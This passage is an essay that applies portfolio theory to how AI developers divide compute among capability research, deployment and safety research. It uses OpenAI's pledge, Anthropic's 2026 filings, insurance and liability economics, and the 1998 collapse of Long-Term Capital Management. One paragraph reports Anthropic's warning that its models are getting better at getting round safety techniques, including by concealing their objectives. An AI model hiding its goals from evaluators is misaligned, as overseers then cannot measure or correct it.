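OpenAI's pledge has a different problem. It fixed an amount of compute, so the share for safety research falls as the company grows, even if nobody changes their mind about the value of that research. In the basic version of the imaginary lab, safety research should get 17 times as much compute when the total grows 17-fold. A falling share could still be right if extra compute soon stopped helping safety research, or if capability research had strongly diminishing returns and so added less risk relative to a larger budget. But the Superalignment team expected to need vast amounts of compute. Three years later Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and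 monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A lab that took this view would probably raise its estimate of what safety research is worth, and under the model it should then raise the share.

OpenAI's quarterly budget looks closer to what the model recommends, since managers could revise each team's compute as they learned more. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute then got worse because it had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, a reason that had little to do with returns. One source disagreed and said the shortage dated from the team's beginning.

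If the majority is right, this is a good argument for fixing a share in advance. The formula assumes one investor with settled preferences, but a company's budget also depends on who takes part in the decision. A rule that managers can't easily change protects safety research from losing compute in an internal dispute, but it also makes the company slower to respond to new evidence.

### The case for simple rules

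Research on ordinary investments gives another reason to prefer fixed shares. An optimiser needs estimates of returns, and if those are bad, it can do worse than a crude rule. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. It used seven datasets of monthly returns, including ones for S&P 500 sectors, industries and international stock indexes.

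In this out-of-sample test, the researchers used each model to choose a portfolio from past returns and then measured how that portfolio did afterwards. They compared return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that a mean-variance investor would consider equally good, and how much trading each strategy required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

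The cause was estimation error. *1/N* (2006), a draft of the same study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, gives an extreme example. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula puts 635 percent of the money into that asset and −535 percent into the other, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. A developer can't allocate negative compute, so its split couldn't be this extreme, but a one-point error could still lead it to put everything into one use.

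DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an investor would need before the basic mean-variance method could be expected to beat 1/N. With inputs typical of the US stock market, the investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Errors in expected returns hurt performance much more than errors in covariances. This is a problem for anyone trying to optimise safety research, where the expected return is the hardest number to estimate.

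The imaginary lab has the same difficulty even with capability research. Suppose it estimates the expected return on capability research from ten independent annual results and knows every other input exactly. The true expected return is 44 percent, but annual returns have a standard deviation of 60 percent, so the estimate has a standard error of 19 percentage points. The table compares the resulting splits for λ = 2 and shows how much guaranteed return the lab gives up by missing the best split.

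| How the lab chooses | Capability research | Deployment | Safety research | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises with the true return | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0 |
| Optimises with an estimate one standard error too high | 83% | 0% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Optimises with an estimate one standard error too low | 15% | 85% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Splits compute equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.7 |

Errors of this size are common, and in either direction they cost the lab more than an equal split would. A fixed safety share can cost even less than an equal split. If the lab reserves 20 percent for safety research when the best share is 5 percent, and divides the rest as well as it can, it gives up only 0.09 percentage points, or about $9 million on a budget of $10 billion.

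This defence has limits. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the poor results came from how DeMiguel and colleagues had estimated the inputs. An article in Benefits Canada makes the related complaint that 1/N ignores essential investment knowledge. DeMiguel and colleagues offered 1/N as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. They expected optimisation to do better when there are few assets, a long record and a best portfolio far superior to an equal split. An AI developer has few uses of compute to choose among but lacks the long record.

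Equal weights are also less natural for compute than for shares, because the split depends on how the developer counts uses. With three uses, safety research gets a third. If the developer counts alignment, interpretability and testing separately, there are five uses and safety research gets 60 percent.

A compromise is to use only the inputs that are easier to estimate. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for models that rely on limited information, such as each asset's volatility. This can work well for shares, whose expected returns are often similar, but expected returns differ much more between uses of compute. Weighting each use in the imaginary lab by the inverse of its variance would put 78 percent of compute into safety research and 2 percent into capability research, only because safety research has the steadiest returns.

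The evidence therefore supports keeping a reasonable share steady when estimates are poor, but it doesn't show what that share should be. It supports the one-third proposal more than OpenAI's pledge, because a third of the budget grows with the budget, while the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then and none that it added later.

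## Anthropic's 2026 disclosures and the missing price of safety work

In autumn 2026 Anthropic published some of the figures that OpenAI never gave for its pledge. In September it estimated how much of its research compute went to safety, and on October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a US company must make before it first sells shares to the public. Outsiders can use these figures to try the model on a real company. Customers' payments put a price on deployment and, indirectly, on capability research. But nobody pays Anthropic for a lower chance of catastrophe, so the main benefit of safety research has no price, and the available substitutes don't supply one.

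### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to a passage of the filing that Gan quotes, so its accounts don't list the three uses separately. Gan could still work out that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users.

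Gan also cites estimates by Epoch AI researchers that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took roughly half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025.

| Developer and period | Research and development | All uses except paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | – |
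| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | at least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | – | at least 73% |

The two columns measure different things. Epoch AI counts inference for all of OpenAI's roughly one billion users, including free users, as deployment, while Gan counts inference for Anthropic's free users in the remainder. Still, the shares clearly change quickly. OpenAI's research share fell by about 25 percentage points in a year, although its research compute probably tripled because its total compute grew so much. Returns estimated under one split may therefore not predict returns under the next one well.

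Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. It also gives Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, since Anthropic's models also do safety research.

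If research takes between 60 and 73 percent of all Anthropic's compute, safety's 6 percent of research compute is between 3.6 and 4.4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in the imaginary lab. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If safety research had the same share then, it used roughly $200 million to $245 million of that. Giving safety a third of research compute, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' proposal would suggest, would multiply the amount by more than five.

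The 6 percent figure is a weak measurement because it covers a single week, and a week of testing before a release could look very different from an ordinary one. It also relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels. Westover and Sheffield argue that a definition meant for limiting capability research should count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies may reframe what they do to escape the limit. Under that rule, some of the 6 percent would probably count as capability work. Larsen and Dean's example disclosure gives 4 percent of compute to non-capability research and 64 percent to capability research, so the non-capability share of research compute is also about 6 percent, but these numbers are illustrative and don't confirm Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which should make later ones more reliable.

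### Returns that customers pay for

Deployment is the easiest use of compute to put into the model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, across all uses. Paying customers received at most 27 percent of the compute over the half-year. If that limit also held for the quarter, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than seven dollars.

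This is an average, but the portfolio model requires the return on the last unit of compute. It also credits deployment with revenue that depends on years of research. Customers pay both for the chips that produce an answer and for the AI model's ability to produce it, and the accounts can't separate the two.

Capability research earns its return later, when better models attract more revenue, and that revenue usually can't be traced to a particular experiment. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only about 10 percent of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company can still estimate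 the return on its whole research programme, much as a drug company can compare its total research budget with sales of the few drugs that succeed.

Part of that return goes to competitors. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to help train its own. A developer deciding how to divide its compute would not count the value that rivals gain this way.

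Anthropic's choices also indicate how it values capability research. Gan points out that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that the company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". It probably could have sold more inference than it did. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would have earned from customers. That valuation includes the benefit of staying ahead of rivals, but it gives a rough floor for the return the company expects.

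The variances are harder to estimate than the averages because the record is short and covers a period of extraordinary growth. Revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this a poor result by the company's standards. But new revenue figures arrive every quarter, so an analyst who is wrong about deployment will find out fairly soon.

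### No buyer and no record

Some safety research also earns money. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations show that the model needs more testing. If better testing methods let the company release a model a month earlier, they are worth roughly a month of that model's profits. Customers may also pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably.

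A lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who never use Anthropic's products, and the company can't charge them for it or exclude those who don't pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good. National defence is the usual example, and governments fund it through taxes because a private seller couldn't collect payment.

If Anthropic could have sold the compute that it gave to safety research, it must value that research at least as highly as the lost revenue. But that value combines prevention with faster releases, reputation and the ability to recruit researchers, and reverse optimisation doesn't separate them. The result also depends on the assumed correlation between safety and capability research. Suppose the imaginary lab had a split like Anthropic's, with 69 percent for capability research, 27 percent for deployment and 4 percent for safety research, and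 the outsider knew that it expected returns of 44 percent from capability research and 12.5 percent from deployment. The implied return on safety research is 1.7 percent if its correlation with capability research is −0.5, and 4.8 percent if the correlation is zero.

There are no past catastrophes to learn from, and their absence is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the monthly hazard of a catastrophe has been constant since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without one would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a hazard above about 6 percent a month. Ruling out a hazard of 0.1 percent a month would take 250 years. The hazard has surely not been constant, since the models have become much more capable. And if the catastrophe is one that nobody survives, anyone who studies the record will find no catastrophe in it, however high the hazard was.

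The missing record affects covariance directly. Let C equal 1 in a year with a catastrophe and 0 in any other year, let p be the probability of a catastrophe, and let R be any measure of how well safety research is going. Then

cov(R, C) = p(1 − p) × (average R when C = 1 − average R when C = 0)

If successful safety research prevents catastrophes, this covariance is negative. But C was 0 in every year observed, so an analyst can estimate only the second average. There are no data for the first, and no observed catastrophes from which to estimate p. More measurements of R wouldn't help estimate the first average or p.

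Developers have to fill this gap with judgment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Even if he is right, the allocation also depends on how much another unit of safety research would reduce that probability. Gan's model includes this effect, but Gan set its size to match other people's judgments.

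### What researchers can measure

Researchers have measured several things that should be related to the missing return. The most promising is how much a piece of research reduces a specific failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

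An experiment like this can yield an approximate rate of return, because the experimenters can record how much compute the agents used and how much less often each failure occurred. A developer could use such numbers to divide compute among safety projects aimed at the same failures. To compare safety research with deployment, it would also need to know how much of the hazard comes from those failures. Halving their frequency might halve the hazard if they account for all of it, but would reduce it by only 5 percent if they account for a tenth. The experiment covers failures that researchers already understand well, in small models. A catastrophe could easily come from a failure that nobody has described yet, or one that appears only in much stronger models.

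Another approach is to ask experts which research looks better. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals and checked how often each model chose the one experts had preferred. The best model did so 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. On 92 pairs, 60 percent is only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

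The human figure matters more for portfolio purposes. If people agree with the experts on about three pairs in four, they share some sense of which proposals are promising, and a funder would be foolish to ignore it. But the formula needs the value of each proposal, and a preference only shows which of two is better, not whether it is worth twice as much or a hundred times as much. The experts also haven't seen which proposals prevent catastrophes, so they can't learn from their mistakes as an investor can.

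The cheapest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. It combined models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, so a developer could have reported progress on safety just by training a larger model. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

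Measuring the return on safety research with a benchmark that mostly tracks general capability would seriously distort a portfolio calculation. The measured return would rise whenever capability research succeeded, so safety research would look like a bad hedge and the portfolio model would cut its share. Ren and colleagues recommended benchmarks that don't track general capability. That removes the false correlation, but a benchmark can be independent of capability and still have nothing to do with catastrophe.

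Since then the models have become a larger obstacle to measurement. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The worry in 2024 was that a better score might reflect a more capable model, but it may now also reflect a model that is better at hiding its failures. If so, the measured return on safety research could rise while the true return falls.

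### Could insurers supply the price?

Insurers routinely price risks that their customers would struggle to price themselves. In a competitive market, a premium is roughly the expected payout plus the insurer's costs. If an insurer charges less for a building with sprinklers, the discount shows how much it expects the sprinklers to save. A discount for AI developers that do more safety research could likewise show how much insurers expect that research to save, and a developer could enter that figure directly into the model.

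Anthropic doubts that such cover is available for the worst cases. Nolan quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes reports that the company also questions whether insurers have the expertise. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

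*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than such a disaster would cause. The company also discloses that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and that it has agreed to cover some other parties' losses without a stated limit (uncapped indemnities). The price of directors' insurance mainly reflects the chance that someone sues the directors, which safety research may do little to change, so it is not a clear market signal about AI risk.

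Insurers cover some AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018, so a business can recover losses if a tool makes more errors than its maker promised. Insurers are also trying to deal with "silent AI", meaning losses from AI under policies that neither mention nor exclude it. They may never have charged for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. If an insurer excludes a risk, the developer cannot observe a premium for it. *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty sees Anthropic's warning as a message to the industry.

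Insurance against a true catastrophe would have a deeper problem than a shortage of money, because the discount for safety work would reflect only the losses the insurer covers. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safety programme would cut its annual chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The programme would prevent $10 billion a year in expected damage. If the developer's policy pays at most $5 billion, the programme would save the insurer only $5 million a year. Even a perfectly informed insurer would therefore offer a discount based on one part in 2,000 of the benefit.

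Insurers also depend on diversification. House fires are mostly unrelated, so an insurer with many houses can predict its total losses well. But if thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. The insurer would then be like Markowitz's investor with sixty railway securities, who barely reduces the risk by buying more of them. And after a permanent loss of human control, a payout may be worth nothing to its recipients.

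Premiums for smaller incidents could still be informative. Data leaks, faulty code and financial losses happen often enough for insurers to learn from claims, and some of the safety work that prevents them probably makes catastrophe less likely too. A discount on those premiums would set a minimum value for that work. But the discount would favour research on frequent, modest failures and could draw compute away from research on dangers that have never produced a claim.

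### Losses larger than the company

A developer following its own incentives would undervalue safety research even if everyone knew the hazard exactly, because its shareholders have limited liability and can lose only what they invested. Steven Shavell (1986) analysed the consequences of limited ability to pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party that can't pay in full for the harm it may cause treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. It therefore takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

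Suppose the developer facing the $10 trillion catastrophe is worth $500 billion:

| | Everyone | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss per year at 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Standard deviation of the loss | $995 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly benefit of cutting the chance to 0.9% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the safety programme costs $1 billion a year, each dollar spent returns ten dollars to the world and 50 cents to the shareholders. Shareholders bear a twentieth of the expected loss but only one four-hundredth of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the loss. Raising λ would make the developer more cautious about its own $500 billion but would still leave out the other $9.5 trillion. The $10 trillion figure is itself arbitrary for a catastrophe that could kill people on a vast scale, and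 economists usually price such losses using the value people place on their lives.

Shareholders can even gain from more variance. Consider a company that owes 100 to its lenders or to people it has harmed. Under a safe plan, its assets will be worth 110, so shareholders keep 10. Under a risky plan, its assets will be worth either 170 or 40, with equal chances. The risky plan has a lower average, 105, and a much higher variance, so a mean-variance investor who owned all the assets outright would reject it. But shareholders get 70 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 35. The people the company owes get 100 or 40, an average of 70, which is 30 less than under the safe plan.

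Economists describe such a share as a call option on the company's assets. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price. It is worth more when that thing's market price varies more, because the holder can decline to buy if the price falls. The effect is strongest when a company's obligations are close to the value of its assets.

Anthropic doesn't look close to that point. Mowshowitz calculates that it has about $131 billion on hand and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. He attributes the $80 billion loss in the accounts mainly to a revaluation of notes as the company's stock rose. But Anthropic has also committed to buying compute under contracts that last up to 20 years. Forlini puts these future commitments at between $542 billion and $567 billion, and Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion. Unlike ordinary debts, they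 bring Anthropic compute in return, some of which it might be able to resell, but it has to pay even if revenue disappoints. In a bad enough slump, suppliers would share the losses, which gives shareholders some reason to favour bold spending on capability research. This effect is probably small for ordinary swings in revenue, but the losses from a catastrophe would exceed the company's worth even if its accounts had been healthy.

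### Reputation, regulation and the charter

The simple account of limited liability leaves out several reasons for a developer to be careful. A catastrophe would harm the developer's shareholders, managers and employees along with everyone else, and it would ruin other companies that many of the shareholders own. Each of these people would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, but a founder who is worried about catastrophe and has voting control can act on that worry directly.

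Harm that never reaches a court can still damage a developer's reputation. EconoTimes lists damage to customer trust among the consequences that Anthropic expects from a severe incident. A developer that loses customers after a minor accident has a commercial reason to invest in safety, and some of that investment may prevent major accidents too. But reputation is part of a company's value, so a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that by losing its reputation. This incentive therefore has the same upper limit as liability.

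Regulation avoids that limit because regulators can act before any harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave the inability to pay as one reason to prefer regulation over lawsuits. A developer required to pass an inspection before training a model must comply whether it is worth $5 billion or $500 billion.

Liability law can also work better under a negligence rule, where a company that took the required care owes nothing. Suppose courts required the $1 billion safety programme and could still function after the $10 trillion disaster. A company that skipped the programme would face a 1 percent chance of losing $500 billion, an expected cost of $5 billion, so it would rather pay the $1 billion. If it were liable regardless of the care it took, the programme would save it only $0.5 billion. But the negligence rule works only if someone can decide how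 much safety research counts as reasonable care, and that again depends on the missing return. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, includes monitoring and independent auditors but, as Gan observes, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

Anthropic's charter and voting arrangements could protect a safety budget from investors who want faster growth. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. After the share sale, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1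 percent of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders.

The strength of these governance arrangements depends on the people who use them. Under Delaware law, stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance, but the people the company might harm cannot. Mowshowitz calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as a refusal to slow down unilaterally.

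A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). Such a delay is costly for a company whose revenue depends on better models, so it is some evidence that the charter and the founders' concerns make a difference. But it doesn't show how much weight the directors give to harm outside the company. Their duty to balance the three interests doesn't require them to put a number on that weight, so two boards could comply with it while giving safety research very different shares of compute.

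## Long-Term Capital Management's collapse in 1998

Investors have far better data than anyone studying AI catastrophe, but they can still badly misjudge the risk of a rare disaster. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people, that began trading in February 1994. The bond trader John Meriwether led it, and his partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund sized its bets using variances and correlations estimated mostly from calm years. In August 1998 it lost 44 percent of its capital.

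### Large bets on small differences

LTCM specialised in convergence trades. It bought one asset, borrowed and sold a similar but more expensive one, and waited for the two prices to converge. In *Arbitrage*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio implied, so LTCM bet on Shell and against Royal Dutch. A fall in the oil price would hurt one side of the trade and help the other by about as much.

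If two shares each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, a long position in one and an equal short position in the other have a combined variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ at 20 percent and an estimated ρ of 0.99, the pair's standard deviation is 2.8 percent. If the true ρ is 0.96, it is 5.7 percent, so overestimating the correlation by 0.03 makes the risk look half as large as it is.

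The expected profit on a pair is also small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to increase it. Investors earned about 40 percent a year after fees in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to them without shrinking its positions. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by US financial regulators, calculates that the remaining $4.8 billion supported more than $125 billion in assets. At that leverage of over 25 to 1, a 4 percent fall in the assets, if not offset by gains elsewhere, would have wiped out the capital. MacKenzie points out that the five biggest investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. But the Working Group thought LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio, a difference that the ratio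 of assets to capital doesn't show.

Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, describes the fund's rule as maximising expected return while keeping perceived risk no higher than that of the US stock market. This is Markowitz's problem with a cap on risk in place of λ. Under this cap, the size of a bet is inversely proportional to its estimated standard deviation. If the fund uses data from calm years and estimates half the true standard deviation, it bets twice as much as it intends to.

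LTCM targeted a standard deviation of $45 million a day, which over a month of 21 independent trading days becomes $45 million × √21, or $206 million. The fund then calculated its value at risk, the loss it would exceed only with a stated small probability. Under the bell curve, 1 percent of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The fund manager Stephen Rahl reports in *Value-at-Risk* that LTCM told investors it was 99 percent confident of losing no more than $105 million in a day or $480 million in a month.

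Value at risk calculated this way is a multiple of the standard deviation, so it contains the same errors. It also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the limit might be. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average of those losses, but it is useful only if someone can estimate them.

LTCM allowed for error, and its record looked to its partners like evidence that they were being cautious. MacKenzie reports that the correlations between its positions had typically been 0.1 or lower over five years, but that it ran its analyses at about 0.3 to be safe. Its model predicted annual volatility (standard deviation) of 14.5 percent, and the actual figure was 11 percent. The fund also tested its portfolio against imagined disasters and bought what amounted to insurance against a default by Italy.

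### August and September

On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors around the world rushed into assets that were safe and easy to sell. The fund had usually bet against those assets and owned their riskier or less tradable counterparts, so prices it expected to converge moved further apart in many markets at once.

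The table compares the losses Rahl lists with the fund's own standard deviations. The last column shows how often a loss at least that large would happen if returns followed the bell curve.

| Period in 1998 | Loss | Standard deviations | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $310 million | 1.5 | once in 15 months |
| June | $450 million | 2.2 | once in 6 years |
| August | over $1.7 billion | 8.3 | once in 1,600 trillion years |
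| August 21 | $550 million | 12.2 | once in more than 10³¹ years |
| September 21 | $550 million | 12.2 | once in more than 10³¹ years |

By the end of August the fund had $2.3 billion in capital and still held over $125 billion in assets, so its leverage had risen above 54 to 1. Selling assets would have reduced that leverage, but LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly without pushing prices further against the fund.

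The fund's weakness then caused further losses. On September 2 Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss, and the letter was soon on the internet. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which pay investors to take on storm risk, fell 20 percent because traders knew that LTCM held some, even though the chance of a hurricane hadn't changed. Banks that had traded options with the fund also began valuing the contracts at prices unfavourable to it, which entitled them to more collateral. MacKenzie's sources estimated that this cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of the September losses that brought it close to bankruptcy.

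On September 23, fourteen financial firms met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The original owners kept the other 10 percent, worth $400 million.

### What the model got wrong

LTCM's August losses look impossible under a bell curve, but much of that improbability comes from the choice of data. According to Rahl, many of LTCM's models used only three years of history. Rahl, citing the finance professor Philippe Jorion, says other recent samples would have given a daily standard deviation of $200 million instead of $45 million. At $200 million, a one-day loss of $550 million is 2.75 standard deviations, which a bell curve predicts about once in 16 months.

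The correlations failed too. LTCM's positions had little in common economically, but MacKenzie reports that their correlations jumped to around 0.7. Suppose the fund had n equal positions, each with standard deviation σ and every pair with correlation ρ. The variance of the whole is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With twenty positions, raising the correlation ρ from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 increases the standard deviation by 46 percent. August would then be a 5.7 standard deviation month instead of an 8.3 standard deviation one, which is still far too rare to be believable. Individual price moves would also have to be about 2.4 times as large as expected for August to be a one-in-a-hundred month. In this simple version, the size of the moves accounts for more of the error than the correlations do.

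Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames short history and concentrated risk, but also LTCM's use of the same table of variances and covariances both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose two unrelated trades each have a true standard deviation of 10 percent, but a short sample shows 8 percent for one and 12 percent for the other. An equal split has a measured risk of 7.2 percent and a true risk of 7.1 percent. Minimising measured variance puts 69 percent into the trade whose risk the sample understates. This lowers the measured risk to 6.7 percent but raises the true risk to 7.6 percent.

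Accounts differ more on why so many positions lost money together. The President's Working Group thought the fund had diversified across countries but not across strategies, since it was betting almost everywhere that gaps between prices would narrow. MacKenzie adds that LTCM's success had attracted imitators, who held many of the same trades. In July 1998 the bank Salomon Brothers, where Meriwether had built his reputation, closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold the positions. After the Russian default other holders also sold, and each sale caused losses for those who still held the same positions.

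Some traders had to sell because losses had taken them past their value-at-risk limits, so a rule meant to control risk probably added to it. Jorion disputes that bank capital rules based on value-at-risk played much of a part. The evidence for MacKenzie's account comes largely from interviews, and nobody knows exactly what the fund's imitators held. If he is right, a longer price record would not have been enough to fix the model, because the correlations depended on who owned the assets, and that changed as the fund's success attracted imitators.

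### Prices with infinite variance

Benoit Mandelbrot had questioned the bell curve 35 years earlier in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), a study of cotton prices. He proposed replacing it with a family of distributions he called stable Paretian. "Stable" means that the sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw. The bell curve is the limiting case, with α = 2. Every other member of the family has a power-law tail with exponent α below 2, so its variance is infinite.

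Any finite sample of returns has a finite variance, even if the distribution it came from has an infinite one. In that case, the sample variance doesn't converge as data accumulate. Suppose the chance that a price move exceeds x is x^(−1.5), for x of at least 1. The largest of 1,000 moves is typically about 100, because the chance of exceeding 100 is one in 1,000. The sample variance averages the squared moves, so this one move adds about 100² / 1,000 = 10 to it. The largest of 8,000 moves is typically about 400, which adds about 400² / 8,000 = 20.

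The largest of n observations adds an amount proportional to n^(2/α − 1) to the sample variance. When α is below 2, this amount grows without limit as n increases. Under the bell curve, the largest of 1,000 observations supplies only about 1 percent of the sample variance, and its contribution shrinks as the sample grows. Mandelbrot noted that with infinite variance the largest term remains an appreciable part of the total. The variance estimate drifts down between big moves, so a market can look safest just before the next one.

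In 1963 the economist Eugene Fama wrote that if the hypothesis was true, the sample variance would be "probably a meaningless measure of dispersion". Much earlier research on prices would also be doubtful, because it relied on statistical methods that assume a finite variance. In 1965 Fama found support for the hypothesis in US share prices.

Later evidence mostly favours a milder view, in which share returns have heavy tails but a finite variance. In 1998 Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and colleagues estimated a tail index of about 3 for US shares. Rahl's count of daily moves in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1896 to 2011, about 29,000 trading days, points the same way:

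| Size of move, in standard deviations | Days expected under the bell curve | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 78 | 480 |
| More than 4 | 1.8 | 202 |
| More than 5 | 0.017 | 87 |
| More than 6 | 0.00006 | 48 |
| More than 8 | effectively 0 | 20 |
| More than 10 | effectively 0 | 9 |

The observed counts don't fit a bell curve at all, but they are quite regular. Moves twice as large are about ten times rarer, whether the doubling is from 3 to 6 standard deviations, from 4 to 8 or from 5 to 10. In a power law, doubling the size divides the frequency by 2^α, so α is about 3.3. This is well above 2, though one index over a turbulent century can't show that α exceeds 2 in every market.

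Extreme moves can also occur when the variance is finite but changes over time. Clark (1971) accepted that price changes don't follow the bell curve but looked for a different cause, an uneven pace of trading. Suppose price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent on nine days in ten, which are calm, and one with a standard deviation of 3 percent on the tenth, which is busy. The overall standard deviation is 1.34 percent. A move of more than five times that size happens about once in 19 months, whereas under a single bell curve with the same overall standard deviation it would happen about once in 7,000 years. Someone who estimates risk from a run of calm days will miss almost all of the risk of such moves.

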